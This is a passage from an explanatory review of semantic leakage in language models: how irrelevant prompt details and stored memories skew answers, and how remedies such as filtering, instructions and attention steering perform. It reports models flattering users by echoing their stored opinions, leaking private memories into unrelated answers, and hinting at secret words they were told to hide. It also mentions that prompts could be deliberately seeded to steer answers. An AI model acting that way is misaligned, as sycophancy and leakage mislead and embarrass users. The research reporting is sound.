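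The types of failure also look familiar. In one, a memory shares a broad theme with an otherwise unrelated question, and models failed these tests 47% of the time on average. In another, the memory and the question share a phrase, so repetition may play a role as well as meaning. In a third, models applied facts about the user to someone else in a similar situation, which resembles the leak from Henry to Michael. The failure rate was highest, at about 61%, when memories about education were combined with questions about health.

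A model has more reason to use a stored memory than a passing remark about koalas, because the system prompt presents memories as facts about the user and the feature is meant to personalise answers. Some of these failures may therefore be deliberate attempts at personalisation that used an irrelevant memory. The user sees the same result either way, and it could be embarrassing if a memory about a divorce comes up in a conversation about work.

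Stored beliefs caused failures even more often than stored facts did. In 200 further tests, a memory recorded the user's opinion, identity or expertise, and the question called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was about 98%. This is more sycophancy than leakage, since the model goes along with what the user believes. Turning off the memories reduced it substantially.

A stored memory could also affect a text without appearing in it. Holtzman and West gave models secret words that never appeared in the models' stories, yet a reader could often work out what they were. Holtzman and West distinguish this from outright disclosure, which other researchers observed 39% to 57% of the time in models instructed to protect private information. If a memory of a user's illness shaped a story in the same way, the user could share the story without realising what it might reveal. No published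 test appears to have checked this with real memories.

### Leaks that do no harm

Many leaks harm no one, as when an invented man who likes mice also likes cheese, or a recipe for a red pan contains tomatoes. In fiction, a leak can even make the text richer, as Smilga's examples showed.

Sometimes the influence makes an answer more accurate, as when Niu and colleagues used a sentence about Russian to steer a model towards "Spanish". Researchers who count every such influence as an error will overestimate the harm.

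Marcus, by contrast, sees even amusing leaks as signs that models connect words without understanding them, and he argues that many hallucinations come from the same kind of overgeneralisation. The North Korean singer illustrates his point. But the overshadowing experiments don't measure what share of hallucinations arises this way, and a model can also make things up because it never learned the relevant fact.

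Someone could also exploit these associations deliberately, by adding words to a prompt that steer the model towards a particular answer.

A leak that is harmless once may be a problem when it happens every time. One story about a girl named Coral who lives by the sea is charming, but if a model gives every Coral a seaside home and every Melody a violin, its stories become predictable. Gonen and colleagues warn that leakage could hurt creative writing, where originality matters. Similarly, one guess that a passer-by is a woman is little evidence about a model, but a model that tends to make the same guess across thousands of answers reproduces the gender stereotype on a large scale.

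## Reducing unwanted associations, and what it costs

A user can try to keep an irrelevant concept from affecting an answer by changing the prompt, and a developer can also change how the model processes the prompt. No published study appears to have measured how either kind of remedy affects Leak-Rate in a text model. Smilga leaves mitigation to future work, and Chen and colleagues call for methods that take account of everything in the context but don't test any. Gonen and colleagues found lower Leak-Rates for Llama models at higher temperatures, but this may only reflect more random answers. The evidence for remedies comes from related problems, mainly secret words, users' opinions and irrelevant documents.

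### Telling the model to ignore something

The easiest remedy is an extra instruction. The closest test of this is an experiment by Holtzman and West, who gave models a word and asked for a story. Compared with stating the word alone, adding an instruction not to mention it or hint at it lowered a reader's accuracy at identifying the word by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4 and stayed at 78% for Claude Opus 4.6.

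The stronger instruction, to avoid every association with the word, made most models write away from it and made the word harder to name. Across seven models, the reader named the exact word in 45 of 210 attempts after the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 after the stronger one. But the stories also became less varied. Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including the ones whose secret word was "violin" or "copper". Similarly, a model trying hard to keep koalas from influencing its answer about a man's diet might avoid salad, even though salad is a good answer.

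Naming the unwanted concept can also make it more probable. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models prompts with a topic, an instruction such as "Do not mention the Eiffel", and up to 1,024 tokens of further text. The forbidden word often became more probable, especially when the further text was about a related subject, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no increase. Neither baseline for this measurement mentioned the word without forbidding it, so contextual entrainment could explain the increase.

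*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* compares how easily researchers could recover a concept from a model's internal state after different prompts. Recovery was easiest after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress the concept, and much harder when the prompt never mentioned it.

Holtzman and West also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a second word instead of the secret one. For Llama 4 Maverick, the reader's accuracy on the secret word fell from 79% to 51%, about chance, but the reader detected the decoy 71% of the time. Accuracy on the secret word fell by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus, while Sonnet's stories showed no such shift from the secret to the decoy. A decoy may help hide a secret, but a user who wants a neutral answer would get a different unwanted association.

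If the material has to stay in the prompt, putting it in the system prompt instead of the user's message may help, as it did with the secret words.

### Removing the material

If "He likes koalas" is deleted from the prompt, the model can no longer attend to it. Starting a new conversation for each task removes everything the user wrote earlier from the context, but if the chatbot's memory feature is on, stored facts can return at the start of the new conversation. Users also have to repeat anything that still matters, and may forget some of it.

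Software can also do the deleting. In Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, the model itself acts as the filter:

1. Give the model the whole prompt and ask it to write out only the useful parts, including the question.
2. Discard the original prompt.
3. Have the model answer the rewritten one.

The name comes from the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In one test, a user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar, adding that they thought it was Johnny Depp but weren't sure. LLaMA-2-70B-chat answered Depp. When it first rewrote the prompt to remove the user's opinion, it correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

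These are the results for 200 prompts of this kind, some of which suggested the right answer instead of a wrong one:

| What LLaMA-2-70B-chat received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Rewritten prompt together with the original | 74.5% |
| Rewritten prompt alone | 80.3% |
| Question without any opinion | 82.0% |

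With only 200 prompts, the gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. The third row is the most informative because the model had a clean version of the question and still did worse when the context also included the original. This agrees with the evidence from suppressed concepts that removing a distraction works better than adding a correction.

The method helped less with mathematics problems that contained irrelevant sentences. Rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the irrelevant sentence was on the problem's topic, and by about 12 points when it was on another topic. Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy.

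Neither test measures semantic leakage. A user's opinion invites sycophancy and often contains the wrong answer, which the model can copy. Opinions were also unusually easy to filter, because the filter was explicitly instructed to remove them. A filter for semantic leakage would have to remove a statement about koalas because it is irrelevant to a question about food, even though the statement is neither an opinion nor false. The koala sentence is also part of the rewriting model's input, so the concept could still affect the new prompt.

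In a third test, the model commented on an argument that the user claimed to like, dislike, have written or not have written. A separate model rated the comments for objectivity, with 5 meaning a completely neutral tone. Rewriting the prompt raised the score from 2.23 to 3.82, above the 3.0 for prompts that never contained the user's opinion. Weston and Sukhbaatar suggest that rewriting also removed persuasive wording from the argument, which would be a loss if the user wanted comments on the wording. But the final prompt also included an instruction to give an unbiased answer, which could have raised the score without any filtering.

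The extra pass requires more computation, especially when the relevant text is long. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models sometimes copied badly, for example by cutting off the end of a long poem. LLaMA-2-70B-chat is now an old model, and newer ones probably copy better. But if the filter wrongly discards a fact, the second pass cannot recover it.

### Reasoning before answering

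A model that writes out its reasoning could note that koalas have nothing to do with the question. But this would mention koalas again in the context, and possibly eucalyptus for the first time. No published study appears to compare Leak-Rates with reasoning on and off. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before it answers, but don't report this comparison.

The evidence from related tests is mixed. In the experiment with users' opinions, asking LLaMA-2-70B-chat to think step by step made its answers worse. Among the chatbots with stored memories, reasoning had no consistent effect.

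*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compares the same models with reasoning on and off, though it studies how a source's presentation affects a model's trust in it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B responded to a plausible-sounding method and largely ignored whether the numbers made sense. Reasoning didn't correct this in any of them, and it changed the size of the presentation effect differently in each model. With reasoning on, the effect grew slightly for Sonnet and Opus when the method was plausible and shrank for Haiku throughout.

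A reasoning model could also discard the distracting text partway through its reasoning. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested this with worked examples, which can mislead a model that copies from a superficially similar problem. The model reasoned with the example in its context. The software then deleted the example, and the model answered from the question and its own reasoning. On competition mathematics and difficult science questions, this worked better than keeping the example throughout but worse than never showing it. One likely reason is that the example had already influenced the reasoning that stayed in the context.

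### Redirecting attention

Someone with access to a model's weights can change how much attention each part of the prompt receives without changing the prompt itself. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, tried this on questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They first measured how much attention each head in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave that document while the model was answering. Only 37 of the 672 heads gave it more than a tenth of their attention on average.

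They then added a fixed vector, called a focus direction, to the queries and another to the keys of the highest-scoring heads:

attention weights = softmax[(Q + α × d_Q) · (K + α × d_K) / √F]

Q and K are the usual queries and keys, d_Q and d_K are the added vectors, and F is the number of entries in each vector. The constant α sets the strength of the change, and setting it to 0 leaves the model unchanged. The researchers trained the two added vectors to increase attention to the right document.

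Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1% with a strength of 0.3 in 20 attention heads. It fell to 45.8% with a strength of 1, because the heads also gave more attention to wrong documents. In a separate experiment, the researchers specified the right document and increased the attention to it directly. Accuracy reached 91.6%, compared with 84.7% when the model received only that document. The heads can greatly affect accuracy, but most of the possible gain depends on knowing in advance which document is relevant.

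Focus directions may not help a model distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text. The vectors were trained on prompts containing only the right document, so training didn't require them to separate it from wrong ones. In the 20-document test, the extra attention came mainly from the "attention sink", the first tokens of the prompt, which receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Attention to irrelevant documents didn't fall and sometimes rose slightly. If the same happened with "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", the influence of "koalas" might not fall either.

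Results on HELMET, a collection of tests with long prompts, were mixed. Zhu and colleagues compared four settings, some of which reduced attention to the documents instead of increasing it, and report that at least one beat the unmodified model in 34 of 48 cases (71%). This is weak evidence of a benefit, because at least one of the four would beat the unmodified model about 80% of the time if the settings made no difference and all five results, including the unmodified model's, varied independently.

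Ventura and colleagues developed DeLeaker, a method that adjusts attention in image generators. These generators turn random noise into a picture over many steps, using attention to combine information about the things in the prompt. Throughout this process, DeLeaker weakens excessive links between different entities, such as a raccoon and a possum, and strengthens the identity of each one. It needs no additional training. On their collection of 1,130 samples, they report less leakage than with any other method they tested, including ones that received extra information, and no loss of image quality or fidelity to the prompt.

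This success doesn't show that the method would work for text. In the image task, the leaked features belong to another animal named in the prompt. The link between koalas and eucalyptus doesn't connect two entities in the prompt, because eucalyptus appears only when the model names it as the food. Weakening the link between "He" and the man's description would also remove information the model needs for other questions.

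"Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" is a closer parallel to the two animals. A similar method could reduce attention from the second sentence to the first, and Chen and colleagues' prompts could be used to test it. The method would have to act on every word of the second sentence, because "Michael" and "favorite" could each carry information from "koalas" to the end of the prompt. But it would also make the model worse at handling "Michael likes the same food as Henry", where the connection between the sentences matters.

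Other changes target narrower effects. Switching off entrainment heads mainly reduces repetition. Using stepping-stone texts or discarding weight updates limits how far newly trained words spread. None of these methods has a published Leak-Rate.

### What a filter has to know

All of these remedies require deciding what is relevant, and that can change with the question. For example, a filter that removes hobbies from medical questions would help when a patient who likes wild mushrooms asks about a sprained wrist, but it could be dangerous when the same patient asks about a stomach ache, because the mushrooms could be the cause.

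Even a fairly accurate filter can do more harm than good. As an invented example, suppose that each of 100 questions contains one irrelevant and one relevant detail, and that a filter judges 90% of each kind correctly. Suppose also that leaving in an irrelevant detail spoils the answer 5% of the time, while removing a relevant one spoils it 60% of the time.

Without the filter: 100 × 5% = 5 spoiled answers

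With the filter: 10 × 5% + 10 × 60% = 6.5 spoiled answers

The filter removes 90% of the irrelevant details but produces more bad answers, because losing a relevant detail does much more damage than keeping an irrelevant one. The filter would be worthwhile if irrelevant details did more harm or if it rarely removed relevant ones.

Leak-Rate alone would not measure this loss. A filter that deleted everything before the last sentence would turn "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" into the control prompt, so the score would be about 50% and the leakage would seem to be gone. A fair test of a remedy also needs prompts in which the earlier sentence should affect the answer, like those used to check whether chatbots used relevant memories. Claude Opus 4.5's good results on both kinds of memory test suggest that the loss can be avoided.

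Reducing unwanted associations can also make a model's writing less coherent and varied, because coherence and variety depend on the same associations. Smilga's smallest model continued the painted-house story in the same way whatever the colour. Making a larger model behave like this would lower its Leak-Rate but make its stories duller. For fiction, it may be better to leave the associations alone and remove a detail only when it keeps producing the same cliché.

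### Checking a prompt by swapping the concept

Users can test for an unwanted influence without access to a model's weights or probabilities:

1. Copy the prompt and replace only the suspect concept with another of the same kind, such as "koalas" with "pandas".
2. Decide in advance which answers would count as related to the original concept, such as eucalyptus or anything Australian.
3. Run each version at least ten times, with the same settings, a new conversation for each run and memory switched off.
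4. Mix the answers together, hide which prompt each one came from, and count the related answers.
5. Compare the two counts, and if they differ clearly, ask whether the concept is a good reason for the difference. If it isn't, delete it from the prompt.

Ten runs are enough to detect only a large effect. If 6 of 10 koala answers and 1 of 10 panda answers are related to koalas, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the counts are 3 and 1, that probability is about 29%, so the user would need more runs.

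A word search can replace the counting when there are few possible answers. Chen and colleagues used short lists of words such as "woman" and "he" to sort answers about gender. Another language model checked 18,240 answers and found 57 mistakes, mostly missed plurals such as "women".

The replacement should be as specific as the original, because a general phrase such as "some store" can cause a small shift by itself. Swapping koalas for pandas avoids this, but it can't detect an influence that both animals share, such as a general shift towards leaves. Ten more runs without the first sentence would reveal such an influence.
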